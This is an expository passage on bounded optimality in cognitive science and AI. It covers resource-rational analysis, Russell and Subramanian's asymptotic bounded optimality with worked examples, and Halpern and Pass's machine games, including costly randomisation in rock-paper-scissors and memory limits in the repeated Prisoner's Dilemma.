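Lewis and colleagues describe two machines that might produce this behaviour, based on two general computer models of the mind, ACT-R and EPIC. The ACT-R machine can select only one response at a time, while the EPIC machine can select several at once. For each machine, the researchers derived the programs that best balanced speed against the risk of a reversal. The predictions accounted for 77 to 89 per cent of the variation in response times on the second task, depending on the experiment, and the ACT-R machine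 came closer to the human data.

Both machines, however, reproduced the familiar slowing when people do two tasks together. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the slowing cannot by itself show a bottleneck in selecting responses. Psychologists cannot use an effect that appears on every plausible machine to work out which machine people have. They need results that depend on the machine, a sensitivity that an engineer would rather avoid.

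A study of eye movements tested this dependence more directly. Participants saw six strings of four letters and had to decide whether all of them were words. The model's program has two thresholds, one for how sure to be about a string before moving the eyes on and one for how sure to be about the whole list before pressing a button. When the payments favoured accuracy over speed, the best thresholds were higher, so the model predicted that people would look at each string for longer, and eye-tracking confirmed that they did.

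The researchers then removed various delays from the model, such as the time needed to prepare and make an eye movement, and derived new thresholds for each altered machine. The machine with all the delays matched people's viewing times best, and the machine with none matched them worst. This held even when the researchers chose the level of perceptual noise that suited each machine best.

The example also shows that the line between machine and environment can be arbitrary. Lewis and colleagues note that they could have treated the perceptual noise as a limit of the agent, but for convenience they treated it as a property of what the agent observes. This choice need not change the predictions, but it does change whether optimality is said to depend on the machine or the environment.

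The environment alone may explain some apparent errors, without any limit on the machine. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards showing A, K, 7 and 2, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 7 on the other. The correct choice is A and 2, but many more people pick A and 7. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that picking A and 7 is a sensible way to gather information in a world where the properties in causal rules are rare, as diseases and symptoms are.

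### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, extend the approach to heuristics, the short-cuts that people use in judgement and choice. They define the best mind for a brain B as the one with the highest expected utility over a lifetime, out of all the minds that B could support. Since nobody can carry out that optimisation, they divide life into episodes and ask which heuristic is best for one kind of decision:

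h* = argmax over h in H_B of { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }

Here H_B is the set of heuristics that the brain can execute, and the cost is what the person gives up by spending time and mental resources on this decision. The formula includes this cost explicitly, whereas in the definition of l_opt, delay matters only through its effects on what happens in the environment.

The analysis has five steps. The researcher describes the problem the mind has to solve, proposes a set of mental operations and their costs, finds the best algorithm that uses them, compares its predictions with data, and revises the assumptions if the predictions are wrong. Lieder and Griffiths hold the brain's limits fixed while deriving the algorithm, but note that large enough changes in those limits, such as those caused by development or exhaustion, may require a new analysis.

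They also relax the dependence on the environment. Nobody experiences enough of the world to adapt to it perfectly, so a second version of the formula averages over the environments that are possible given the information a person has from evolution and experience. A heuristic can then be optimal for that information even if it does badly in the person's actual environment.

Some of the resulting optima hold over a range of machines. In a model that Lieder and Griffiths describe, an agent simulates the outcomes of its options before each choice, and each simulation takes time away from later decisions. The agent earns the most per unit of time by running only one simulation per choice whenever acting takes at most three times as long as simulating. Its choices then look erratic, because it tends to pick each option about as often as that option pays off instead of always picking the better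 one.

People, too, can lose little without choosing the best program. Lieder and Griffiths report that in one set of planning experiments, people's planning operations agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time, but they still achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of decisions and the time spent.

The structure of the best design can also change. According to *dual-process theories*, people have a fast, intuitive system for making decisions and a slow, deliberate one. In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) point out that having more systems makes an agent more flexible, but choosing between them takes time and effort. Making this choice is a form of *metareasoning*, which is computation used to decide which further computations are worth doing.

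Milli and colleagues found that the best number of cognitive systems depends on how variable the environment is and how hard it is to decide which system to use. An earlier conference paper, *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (Milli, 2017), covered both a single choice between two options and planning in a model where each action leads to new states with given probabilities. When two systems were best, one was fast but error-prone and the other slow but accurate. This arrangement was optimal over a plausible range of conditions but not in every environment, so a mind with two systems could have more than the optimal number in a simpler environment.

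### Choosing the limits to fit the data

A critic may object that such explanations are too easy to produce. If the best program for one hypothetical machine predicts the wrong behaviour, the researcher can assume another machine and try again. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014), who defend the method, describe it in much the same way. They treat a failed prediction as an opportunity to revise the theory of the limits, so "the optimality assumption is maintained (but not tested)". Lieder and Griffiths, however, allow the analysis to end with a substantial gap between prediction and behaviour if the researcher has made reasonable attempts to model the limits accurately.

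Lewis and colleagues reply that the researcher derives the program without using the data to be explained. Once the researcher has specified the machine, the environment and the utility function, expected utility alone determines the program, whether or not it resembles what people do. This leaves the researcher far less freedom than fitting the strategy itself to the data would. But the researcher can still adjust the machine first. Lewis and colleagues left the noise level in the eye-movement model open and compared a range of settings with the human data. They also concede that a different machine, or a different set of environments, might have matched the behaviour as well.

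The explanation is therefore only as good as the independent evidence for the limits. In the eye-movement model, the delays came from earlier research on reading and response times. In the two-task experiments, the researchers set the durations of each participant's mental processes using data other than the behaviour they wanted to explain. In the one experiment where participants varied enough, these individual models accounted for a significant part of the differences between them.

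New predictions provide better evidence than a good fit to old data. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer search for the best ways of choosing between gambles when looking up each payoff has a cost. When stakes are low and one outcome is much more probable than the others, the search produced a heuristic that nobody had described before. A person using it looks only at payoffs for the most probable outcome and stops at the first one that is high enough. A follow-up experiment found that people use this strategy, specifically on the kinds of problem where it is optimal.

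Other results are harder to interpret. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging whether more dots are moving left or right, people gather more evidence than would maximise their reward per unit of time. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether this is a departure from optimality or whether the researchers left out a cost or goal that matters to the participants.

The limits of the human mind are also unclear. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, observe that the brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, yet people cannot follow two conversations at once. People recognise faces effortlessly but struggle with two-digit arithmetic. Some theories attribute mental limits to a shortage of metabolic energy, but meta-analyses have not supported them. Musslick and Masís suggest that some limits result from a sensible trade-off, in which using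 the same neural resources for several tasks speeds up learning but makes the tasks interfere with one another.

Learning can also change these limits. With practice, people can separate the neural representations of two tasks, which makes it easier to do both at once. They can also group visual features into larger units, which lets them hold more in memory, though less precisely. Musslick and Masís write this as B_(t+1) = L(c_t, B_t, E), where B_t is the agent's limits at time t, c_t is its mental operations, E is the environment and L is the effect of learning. The agent's mental operations now therefore affect which machine it will have later.

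The strict definition can accommodate this by counting whatever learning cannot alter as M, and whatever it can alter as part of the program's internal state, which M updates at every step. A best program still exists, but it must manage a lifetime of learning, and finding it is much harder than finding two thresholds or a sequence of rules. Russell and Subramanian foresaw a related difficulty for artificial agents that learn. If the program is too small, it may never settle into a stable optimal configuration, and the agent will have to adapt to a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete.

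## The view that optimality should hold up to a constant factor of speed

By the strict definition, a program is not optimal if it needs a machine 10 per cent faster to match the best program. Russell and Subramanian suspected that this standard would allow few general results, so they turned to complexity theory for a looser one. Complexity theorists see no real advance in replacing a multiplication by 2 with a quicker equivalent instruction. As Russell and Subramanian put it, "absolute efficiency is the aim, asymptotic efficiency is the game". They defined *asymptotic bounded optimality* (ABO), which compares a program with its rivals but lets it use a machine with more speed or memory than theirs, by a constant factor.

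### Average-case and worst-case ABO

Let kM stand for the machine M made k times as fast, or given k times the memory. A program l is *average-case ABO* in a class of environments E on M if

there exists k such that, for every program l′, V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E)

Here l runs on the improved machine, every program it is compared with runs on the original one, and the same k must work for all the comparisons.

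The three rules from the earlier example, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, show how this differs from strict optimality. With a known deadline of 6 seconds, r3 earns nothing on M because it finishes a second late. It is still ABO, because on a machine 7/6 times as fast it finishes on time and earns 0.7. Rule r1 is not ABO, because it earns 0.2 however fast the machine is.

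The worst-case version needs a number n(E) that measures the complexity of each environment. Let V*(l, M, n, E) be the lowest value that l has on M in any environment of complexity n in the class. Then l is *worst-case ABO* if

there exist k and n0 such that, for every program l′ and every n > n0, V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Russell and Subramanian describe a program that is optimal up to a constant factor as "basically along the right lines", because it needs only a faster or larger machine to do as well as any other program in the worst case. They use this worst-case version in their proofs and report that the average-case version gives almost identical results.

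A program can still be average-case ABO without being worst-case ABO. On a machine with finite memory, the bounded optimal program is always average-case ABO, with k = 1, but it may fail the worst-case test, which compares programs separately at every level of complexity above n0. If very complex environments are rare, the program with the best average may give up on them at once, and it would still do so on a faster machine.

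### Why the machine gets faster

In complexity theory, giving a program k times as long to run is equivalent to running it on a machine k times as fast. For agents the two differ, because an agent program controls its own running time and trades it against the quality of its answer. A program designed to stop at a certain point will stop there however much time it has, and extra time after a deadline has no value. Russell and Subramanian consider slowing down the whole environment instead, but call this a less realistic version of their own proposal; a postal service, for example, can buy a faster chip more easily than it can slow down the mail.

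With this choice, classical optimality becomes a special case of ABO. In Russell and Subramanian's *classical task environment*, the program receives one input and earns 0 for a wrong answer and u(T) for a correct answer after running time T, where u is positive and decreases as T grows. By Theorem 8, a program is classically optimal for a problem if and only if it is worst-case ABO, with respect to speed, in the corresponding class of task environments.

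The proof is short. Let T_l(n) be the longest that program l takes on M for any input of size n. On kM it takes T_l(n)/k, so its lowest value is u(T_l(n)/k), and the condition for ABO becomes

u(T_l(n)/k) ≥ u(T_l′(n))

Since u decreases, this holds exactly when T_l(n) ≤ k·T_l′(n), which is the condition for a classically optimal algorithm. A competing program that gives a wrong answer on some input of size n has a lowest value of 0 at that size, so it can't do better than a correct program.

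Proving that a program is ABO can therefore be as hard as solving open problems in complexity theory. Orton (2023), in *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives*, argues that a general theory of how limited computers should play games would have to cover a game whose goal is to factor large integers. The theory would then have to include specific results about the best factoring program, which complexity theorists have been unable to provide. By theorem 8, a proof that some factoring program is ABO would show that no other factoring program is faster by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Russell and Subramanian avoid this difficulty in their main construction by starting from programs that are already ABO for particular deadlines.

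### One program for every deadline

Plain ABO is still defined for one value function, and so for one deadline or one cost of delay. Russell and Subramanian wanted a program that would do well under any time pressure. They consider families of value functions that rank the available actions the same way and differ only in how value depends on time. One family contains every cost of delay c, another contains every probability distribution for the deadline, and the two can be combined. A program is *universally ABO* if it is ABO for every value function in the family.

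They build one by adapting a construction that Russell and Zilberstein published in 1991. It starts with *contract algorithms*, which must be given their running time in advance and produce no useful answer before that time is up. It turns them into an *interruptible algorithm*, which can stop at any time and return the best answer found so far.

Choose a time ε shorter than the run time of any program that does something. For j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, let l_j be a program that is ABO for a known deadline of 2^j·ε. The universal program runs them in order, starting afresh each time:

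l_U = [l_0 · l_1 · l_2 · …]

After each program it checks whether to stop. The deadlines double, so the earlier programs together always take less time than the current one is allowed.

A factor of 4 in speed makes up for the agent's ignorance of the deadline. Suppose first that each l_j is strictly optimal for its own deadline. On a machine k times as fast, l_j takes at most 2^j·ε/k, so the universal program has finished everything up to l_j by

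(ε + 2ε + … + 2^j·ε)/k = (2^(j+1) − 1)·ε/k

Now interrupt both l_U on kM and some rival on M at a time t, where t is later than 2^(j−1)·ε but no later than 2^j·ε. The answer from l_j is at least as good as the rival's, because l_j is the best program for a deadline of 2^j·ε and the rival has had no more time than that. It only remains to check that l_U has finished l_j by then. In the worst case the interruption comes just after 2^(j−1)·ε, so the condition is

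(2^(j+1) − 1)/k ≤ 2^(j−1)

With k = 4 this holds for every j. With k = 3.9 it holds up to j = 4 and fails from j = 5, since 63/3.9 is slightly more than 16. The 4 is the product of two factors of 2. One is needed because l_j may have been designed for almost twice as much time as the rival had, and the other because l_U has to run all the shorter programs first. This does not settle whether a different schedule of deadlines could need less than 4.

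If the programs l_j are only ABO, each may need a machine k_j times as fast and environments more complex than some n_j. By Russell and Subramanian's lemma 6, the universal program then needs a speed factor of at least 4 times the largest k_j, and environments more complex than the largest n_j. The lemma assumes that the largest k_j and n_j exist, which an endless sequence of programs does not guarantee. They do exist if there is a latest possible deadline, since only finitely many of the l_j can then matter.

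### The construction with three rules

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the construction with r1, r2 and r3. The shortest run time is 2 seconds, so they set ε to 1 second. No rule finishes within 1 second. r1 is the best rule that finishes within 2 seconds and is still the best within 4, and r3 is the best within 8. The universal program is therefore [Λ, r1, r1, r3, …], where Λ is the null program, which does nothing.

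They compare the universal program with r1 r2, which earns 0.25 and is optimal on M when the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. At the same speed, the universal program earns only 0.16, because it finishes r1 at 2 seconds, spends 2 more running r1 again, and would not finish r3 until 11 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes r3 at 2.75 seconds, and its answer at every moment is at least as good as the one r1 r2 has on M.

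In this example, a factor of 4 is more than enough. The table gives the universal program's expected reward at several speeds, calculated with the formula for V(s) in the preceding section.

| Speed relative to M | When r3 finishes | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 seconds | 0.16 |
| 1.31 | 8.4 seconds | 0.25 |
| 11/7 (about 1.57) | 7 seconds | 0.32 |
| 2.2 | 5 seconds | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2.75 seconds | 0.55 |

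For this distribution of deadlines, a machine about 1.31 times as fast is enough for the universal program to match r1 r2. At 11/7 times the speed, the universal program finishes r3 at the same moment that r1 r2 finishes r2 on the slower machine, so it does at least as well whatever the deadline. At 2.2 times the speed, it does at least as well, at any deadline, as every program a designer could build from the three rules on M. The general factor is larger because the proof has to cover the worst combination of run times and deadlines.

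ABO compares l_U on a fast machine with other programs on a slow one, so it doesn't limit how much worse l_U can do than other programs on the same machine. On M, l_U earns 36 per cent less than the best program. If both run on 4M, the best sequence earns about 0.58 and l_U about 4 per cent less, because 4M is so fast that the wasted time hardly matters.

### How the universal program knows when to stop

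The construction ensures that a good answer is available at every moment, but the agent must still decide when to act on it. In a task where delay lowers utility at a fixed rate, no event marks when deliberation stops being useful. An agent that kept running l_U would keep losing utility after its answers had stopped improving.

For tasks in which the value of an action depends on time in a known way, Russell and Subramanian give the universal program l_U an *aspiration level*, which is the worst-case quality that the specialised program l_i has reached by the time it acts on M. The universal program stops as soon as one of its component programs reaches this level. By lemma 6, on a fast enough machine it does so no later than l_i does on M. They conclude in theorem 9 that l_U with a suitable aspiration level is universally ABO in such tasks.

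In the three-rule example with a time penalty of 0.05 per second, the best program on M is r3, with a value of 0.35. With an aspiration level of 0.7, the universal program on 4M stops after 2.75 seconds and achieves a value of about 0.56. At any penalty above 0.1 per second, the right aspiration level is 0 and the agent acts at once.

The aspiration level plays the same role here as in Simon's satisficing designs, and choosing it is not trivial. It differs between value functions and may also vary with the complexity of the environment. To set it, a designer has to know how well the specialised program would do. The code of l_U stays the same under every time pressure, but the agent still needs an aspiration level that depends on the time pressure it faces.

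When the deadline is uncertain, a herald can signal when to stop. By Theorem 10, l_U is universally ABO in tasks with stochastic deadlines if it stops when the herald arrives. No aspiration level is necessary.

Russell and Subramanian wrote code that constructs universal programs and applied it to their simulated mail sorter, this time using networks whose accuracy rises more slowly, reaching 1 − e^(−0.2t) after t seconds. On a machine four times as fast as M, one universal program had higher throughput and accuracy than the optimal specialised program on M for every arrival distribution in the range they tried. Lemma 6 predicts a result of this kind. Since the specialised programs ran at a quarter of the speed, the comparison doesn't show how much worse the universal program would perform than the specialised ones if both ran on M.

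A more practical benefit appears when designers combine programs. Suppose one program cleans up an image and another reads the digits in it. The designer has to divide the available time between them, which is difficult if nobody knows how much time there will be. Zilberstein and Russell showed in 1993 that, for a known total, the best division can be found in time proportional to the size of the system, provided the components form a tree with limited branching. The doubling construction then turns the solutions for known totals into a system that works for unknown ones. The result is optimal only among combinations of the given components.

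### Changes of speed and changes of machine

Russell and Subramanian claim that asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) makes the study of bounded systems as independent of the machine as asymptotic complexity makes the study of classical programs. This claim is easiest to defend when machines differ only by a constant factor in speed, but even then it holds only under a condition.

A program that is ABO on M is also ABO on any slower machine, with a larger k to compensate. Slowing the machine can't help competing programs, as long as programs on the faster machine could have waited. But a program can stop being ABO when the machine gets faster. With a known deadline of 6 seconds, r2 is optimal on M and therefore ABO. On 2M, r3 finishes in time and earns 0.7, while r2 earns 0.5 at any speed, so no value of k makes r2 ABO there. This can't happen in classical task environments, where a faster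 machine shortens every program's running time by the same factor and so doesn't change how the programs compare.

Universal ABO removes the problem for families that include every deadline. If nothing else in the environment changes while the agent thinks, a deadline of 6 seconds on 2M is equivalent to a deadline of 12 seconds on M, which the universal program already handles with the same k. So for these agents, a guarantee that holds for every deadline also holds when the machine's speed changes by a constant factor.

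Russell and Subramanian were more cautious in their conclusion, where they speculated that ABO designs would be stable over fairly wide variations in speed, memory and environmental complexity if the machine was neither too small nor too powerful. A slight change in speed can considerably alter the best design for a very small machine, while an agent on a very powerful one can compute the classically optimal decision.

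Machines of different types can differ in speed by more than a constant factor. The zigzag program for palindromes takes about n²/4 steps and the two-tape copying program takes about 3n, so the zigzag program would need a speed-up of about n/12 to match it. This factor grows with n, so no fixed k is enough, and by theorem 8 the zigzag program is not ABO on a two-tape machine.

Complexity theorists handle such differences by grouping problems into broad classes such as P, which, by the invariance thesis, are the same for all reasonable machines. ABO has no equivalent of P. One could let k grow as a polynomial in n, but l would then need a machine that gets faster as its environments get more complex, and no such machine is available to designers. Russell and Subramanian hoped that later work would produce a counterpart of big-O notation for utility, which could also describe programs that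 fall short of the best.

### The measure of complexity and the size of the factor

Russell and Subramanian do not say what makes a measure of complexity suitable, and which programs are worst-case ABO can depend on the measure chosen. Suppose a class contains one task for every possible known deadline of d seconds, and the agent has the usual three rules. If longer deadlines count as more complex, so that n = d, r3 is ABO because it is the best program whenever n exceeds 7. The null program is not ABO because it always earns 0.

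Someone else might measure complexity by how many decisions the agent must make per minute, so that n = 60/d. When n exceeds 30, the deadline is less than 2 seconds and no rule finishes on M. Every program then earns 0 on M, so every program, including the null program, is worst-case ABO. Both measures reasonably describe what makes a task demanding, but only the other one gives a result that could help a designer.

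The average-case definition doesn't use n, so this objection doesn't affect it, but it has the weakness of setting no upper limit on k. Suppose an exhaustive chess program finds, in every position, the move with the highest expected score against the opponents it will meet, but takes 10^50 times too long on M and loses every game on time. On a machine 10^50 times as fast, it would move in time, and no program on M could have a better average result than it would have there. The exhaustive program is therefore average-case ABO on M.

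Bounded optimality was meant to exclude this kind of program. The same reasoning applies to any calculatively rational program whose running time has an upper limit across its environments, because a large enough k always makes it fast enough. Orton says that optimal play would require evaluating at least 10^120 board states, which would make k even larger, but any finite k satisfies the definition.

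Russell and Subramanian anticipated this difficulty, writing that they would be happy with an ABO program for a non-trivial task on a non-trivial machine "unless k were enormous". The condition is sensible, but it is not part of the definition, and they don't say how large k would have to be. Large constants are a familiar problem for asymptotic results. *2006* (2007), a survey of the history and prospects of AI, raises the problem for a general problem solver that is nearly as fast as the best one apart from an additive constant. In complexity theory, a better growth rate eventually outweighs any constant, but average-case ABO involves no growing quantity, so a program that is 10^50 times too slow remains that slow.

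Under the worst-case definition, growth in board size matters again. On n × n boards with a fixed time limit, exhaustive search soon needs more time than any fixed speedup k can provide as n grows. The exhaustive program is then not ABO if at least one rival on M still earns something in the worst case on large boards.

### Rivals that store the answers

The order of the quantifiers in the worst-case definition creates a further problem, which Russell and Subramanian do not discuss. The definition fixes k and n0 before the rival l′, so the same threshold must work against every rival. For any size n above that threshold, some rival stores the correct answer to every input of size n. It reads the input, follows the matching branch of its table and answers after about n steps. To be ABO, l must stay within a factor k of this time at every size above n0, so no program whose running time grows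 faster than n can qualify.

Palindromes are again a good test, this time with one tape. A Turing machine for strings of 1,000 zeros and ones could have enough rules to remember the first 500 symbols and compare them with the rest as it reads. It would need more than 2^500 rules, but it would finish in 1,000 steps, while the zigzag program takes about 250,000. For strings of any other length, it could zigzag. Such a machine exists for each length n, and on strings of that length it is n/4 times as fast as the zigzag program. So for any k, the machine for a length above 4k is more than k times as fast on strings of that length.

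None of this contradicts Hennie's proof that recognising palindromes with one tape takes time at least proportional to n², because each of these machines still takes that long on sufficiently long strings. But the definition of a classically optimal algorithm has the same order of quantifiers. Under a literal reading of it, the zigzag program would not be optimal even on a one-tape machine, which is surely not what Russell and Subramanian intended.

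Choosing n0 after the rival repairs the definition:

there exists k such that, for every program l′, there exists n0 such that, for every n > n0, V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

A stored table now helps a rival only up to the largest size in the table, and n0 can be larger than that. The rival has to compute its answers for sizes beyond the table.

If each algorithm is a Turing machine with its own alphabet, k also has to be chosen after the rival. Otherwise, by the linear speedup theorem, any program that takes much more than linear time would have a rival more than k times faster on long inputs. For an agent on a fixed machine, k doesn't need to depend on the rival, and letting it do so would weaken the requirement too much, because no single faster machine would then have to be enough against every rival.

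A stored table's advantage over a program also depends on how quickly the machine can look up an entry. A machine with direct access to any memory address can look up one of 2^n entries in about n steps. Russell and Subramanian's classical task environments use a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. If it has to move along the tape to reach the right entry, the search may take about 2^n steps, and the table then has an advantage only over programs that are slower still.

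### Finite machines and unlimited environments

A table of yes-or-no answers for every n-bit input takes 2^n bits. The 8-megabyte computer from the chess example has only 2^26 bits, so it can't hold a complete table for inputs longer than 26 bits, and quadrupling its memory would raise that limit by only 2 bits. On a machine with finitely many programs, the order of the quantifiers makes no difference, because if each rival has its own threshold, the largest threshold works for all of them.

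Partial tables remain useful on finite machines, and there is no reason to exclude them. Orton studies games like chess in which players memorise strong moves beforehand but have limited memory for them. A designer comparing chess programs would want to include rivals that store moves in this way.

Finite memory creates a different difficulty for worst-case ABO. Each machine has only finitely many programs, but the definition assumes environments of unlimited complexity. Even at one bit per square, a board with 8,192 squares on each side would fill all 2^26 bits of memory. If every program has the same worst-case value on boards above some size, for instance because a strong enough opponent always wins, then every program is worst-case ABO, because the definition ignores boards below size n0, where the programs differ.

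If M is idealised as a machine with unlimited memory, the condition on large environments has some content again. But M then has infinitely many programs, so the order of the quantifiers matters and there may be no best program. By theorem 8, each of Blum's problems without a fastest program corresponds to a class of task environments in which no program is worst-case ABO.

A designer can avoid both difficulties by stating a particular k and the range of n over which the comparison should hold. The result for agents built from timed rules already has nearly this form. In Russell and Subramanian's model, the quality of a rule's answer doesn't depend on n, so if the component programs are strictly optimal for their deadlines, a machine four times as fast is enough at every level of complexity.

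## The view that computation is a cost in the agent's utility

Economists often model an agent as maximising expected utility minus a penalty for the time, memory or effort it uses to make a decision. This approach does not require a constant factor of speed or environments of unlimited complexity. But the agent's best choice can depend on the machine to the extent that the penalty does.

### Deciding how much to think

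An agent that counts thinking as a cost must decide how long to think, and that decision also takes thought. If it counts the cost of that thought too, it must decide how long to spend on the first decision, and so on without end. Metalevel rationality stops the regress by ignoring the work of choosing how to deliberate. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, note the paradox that an agent with limited resources would face a harder problem than a perfectly rational one, because it would have to optimise under constraints.

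They answer that the agent must not reason about its constraints. It tries options at random, keeps the best one so far and acts when its resources run out. In one example, the options are numbers from 1 to 10 and each draw lowers the agent's utility by 0.02, so about 35 draws is the best trade-off. The modeller has to work out that figure because the calculation requires the distribution of the numbers.

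Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, assume instead that people already know, from experience or analysis, what each available program does and what it costs. They don't include the cost of finding the best program. They considered including it, but it is then unclear what counts as an optimal decision for someone who has not yet worked out the probabilities and utilities. Bounded optimality also leaves out the cost of finding the program, so none of these approaches accounts for the whole regress.

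### Choosing a program instead of an action

In Halpern and Pass's *machine games*, each player chooses a program, which they represent as a Turing machine. The program l receives the player's private information t and outputs an action l(t). A *complexity function* C assigns a number C(l, t) to running l on t. With one player, the expected utility of a program is

U(l) = Σ over t of Pr(t) · u(t, l(t), C(l, t))

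C can stand for running time, memory, the program's length or the difficulty of finding it. With several players, a player's utility may also depend on the complexity of the others' programs, for example if the player only wants to be faster than a rival.

In one of their examples, a player can bet on whether a random odd number between 2^100 and 2^101 is prime. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong answer loses 1,000, and declining to bet earns 1. Programs that finish in less than 2 units of time are free, and slower ones cost 2. Every primality test is slower than that, so testing earns 2 − 2 = 0. Always answering "composite" is free but loses about 27 on average, because about 3 per cent of odd numbers of this size are prime. The best program therefore always declines. If computation were free, as in standard game theory, the player would always work out the answer.

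For any particular number, however, the best program gives the right answer without testing and earns 2. In ordinary games with private information, a strategy that is best overall is also best given whatever the player learns. Halpern and Pass show that this no longer holds when computation reduces the player's utility. The best program depends on the whole range of numbers the player might see, just as the best chess program depends on more than one position.

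It also depends on C. Suppose the free time is enough for a randomised test but not for any deterministic one. If the randomised test errs with probability e, it earns 2(1 − e) − 1,000e on average, which beats declining when e is below 1 in 1,002. Making the machine faster has the same effect as allowing more free time.

The value of advice can also depend on the machine. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Opening it adds 10 to the player's utility, and searching for more than 2^20 steps subtracts 10. By the usual measure, learning the first 20 digits is worth nothing, because it doesn't change the probabilities of what is inside. But if each attempt takes one step, a player who knows those digits can always open the safe without penalty, while a player who doesn't can try only about a million of the trillion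 combinations and gains about 0.00001 on average. On a machine a little over a million times as fast, the player could try every combination without penalty, and the advice would be worthless.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a charge for randomising

The usual standard for rational play among several players is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's utility for using a program that always plays the same move and 2 for using one that randomises, and the game then has no equilibrium.

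To see why, suppose one player randomises. The expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from the three fixed moves, so some fixed move does at least as well against the same opponent, and it costs 1 less. So neither player can randomise in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one would gain by switching to the move that beats the other's. The argument works for any costs, provided the fixed moves cost the same and randomising costs more.

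There is still no equilibrium if the first 10,000 steps of every program are free. A program that tosses a fair coin T times has 2^T equally likely outcomes. Since 2^T is not divisible by 3, no program with a time limit can play rock, paper and scissors with probability exactly 1/3 each. A program can come very close by tossing the coin twice, assigning a move to three of the four results and trying again after two tails. If all 10,000 tosses come up tails, it plays rock. When both players use this program, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by switching to another, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium.

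Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium always exists if randomising does not reduce a player's utility, players choose from finitely many deterministic programs, there are finitely many types of private information, and payoffs are computable. Using other programs can reduce utility by any amount.

The opposite problem is that a modeller can obtain almost any equilibrium by choosing the costs. For any strategies that programs can carry out, the modeller can make them the best choice, whatever the other players do, by assigning a high enough cost to every alternative. Halpern and Pass raise this objection themselves and reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be inferior because switching takes effort. This is plausible, but it explains a particular case only if someone has measured the effort separately.

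### Memory and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has been the main test of these ideas. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. When both players use it, the only profitable change for either is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2.

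To defect for the first time in round N, the last round, a finite automaton must pass through N different states, because if it returns to an earlier state while its opponent keeps cooperating, it will repeat the same moves for ever. If both players have at least the two states that tit for tat requires but fewer than N, neither can exploit the last round, and it is an equilibrium for both to play tit for tat.

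Neyman gives much wider limits in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. He showed in 1985 that, for any positive integer k, some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within 1/k of full cooperation if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published a related result for a wider class of games. Neyman's later theorem covers both results and requires only that the smaller automaton's number of states grows without bound but more slowly than any exponential function of T.

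These equilibria work by using up the automata's memory. Each player must begin with a long sequence of moves that Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls "a password to heaven". Remembering the sequence takes up states the player would need to recognise the end of the game. But with 2^T states, an automaton can remember everything its opponent has done in T rounds, so it can carry out any strategy. Cooperation then unravels from the last round backwards, as it does for unbounded players.

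Cooperation therefore survives large changes in the size of the automata. Squaring the number of states makes no difference in a long enough game, provided the number remains polynomial in T. But the theorems concern games of growing length, so they do not guarantee cooperation in a game of, for example, 100 rounds. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* also objects that patterns designed to exhaust an automaton break down under noise.

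The kind of machine matters too. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) compares finite automata with perceptrons, which add up weighted inputs and respond when the total passes a threshold. Each can carry out strategies that the other can't. With Turing machines, one can limit program length instead of the number of states, which gives a different threshold for cooperation. According to *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines*, Lacôte showed in 2005 that cooperation is then possible if and only if the shortest description of one player's strategy is substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

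These results limit memory, but Halpern and Pass put a price on it. In their version, the program receives the opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory. Programs that use memory pay at least α, and a reward in round m counts for δ^m times its face value. Tit for tat is then an equilibrium in a game of N > 2 rounds if δ is between 0.5 and 1 and

α ≥ 2δ^N

The right-hand side is the discounted gain from defecting in the last round. With δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the condition holds for games of 29 rounds or more. In a 10-round game, defecting in the last round gains about 0.7, well above the cost of the memory. Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If players then cooperated less, that would be evidence that remembering the round number has a cost.

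Rubinstein models players of an infinitely repeated game who first maximise their average payoff and then, among equally good automata, prefer the one with the fewest states, and so the least memory. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Suppose both players use an automaton that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever. Neither automaton ever enters its punishing state, so each player prefers to delete it. The opponent can then defect without being punished.

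Another two-state automaton avoids this by using its punishment at the start. It first defects, and moves to its cooperative state only if the opponent defects too. If the opponent later defects, it returns to the first state. Two such automata defect once and then cooperate forever, which gives each an average payoff of 3. Against this automaton, a one-state automaton averages only 2.5 if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates, so deleting a state isn't worthwhile.

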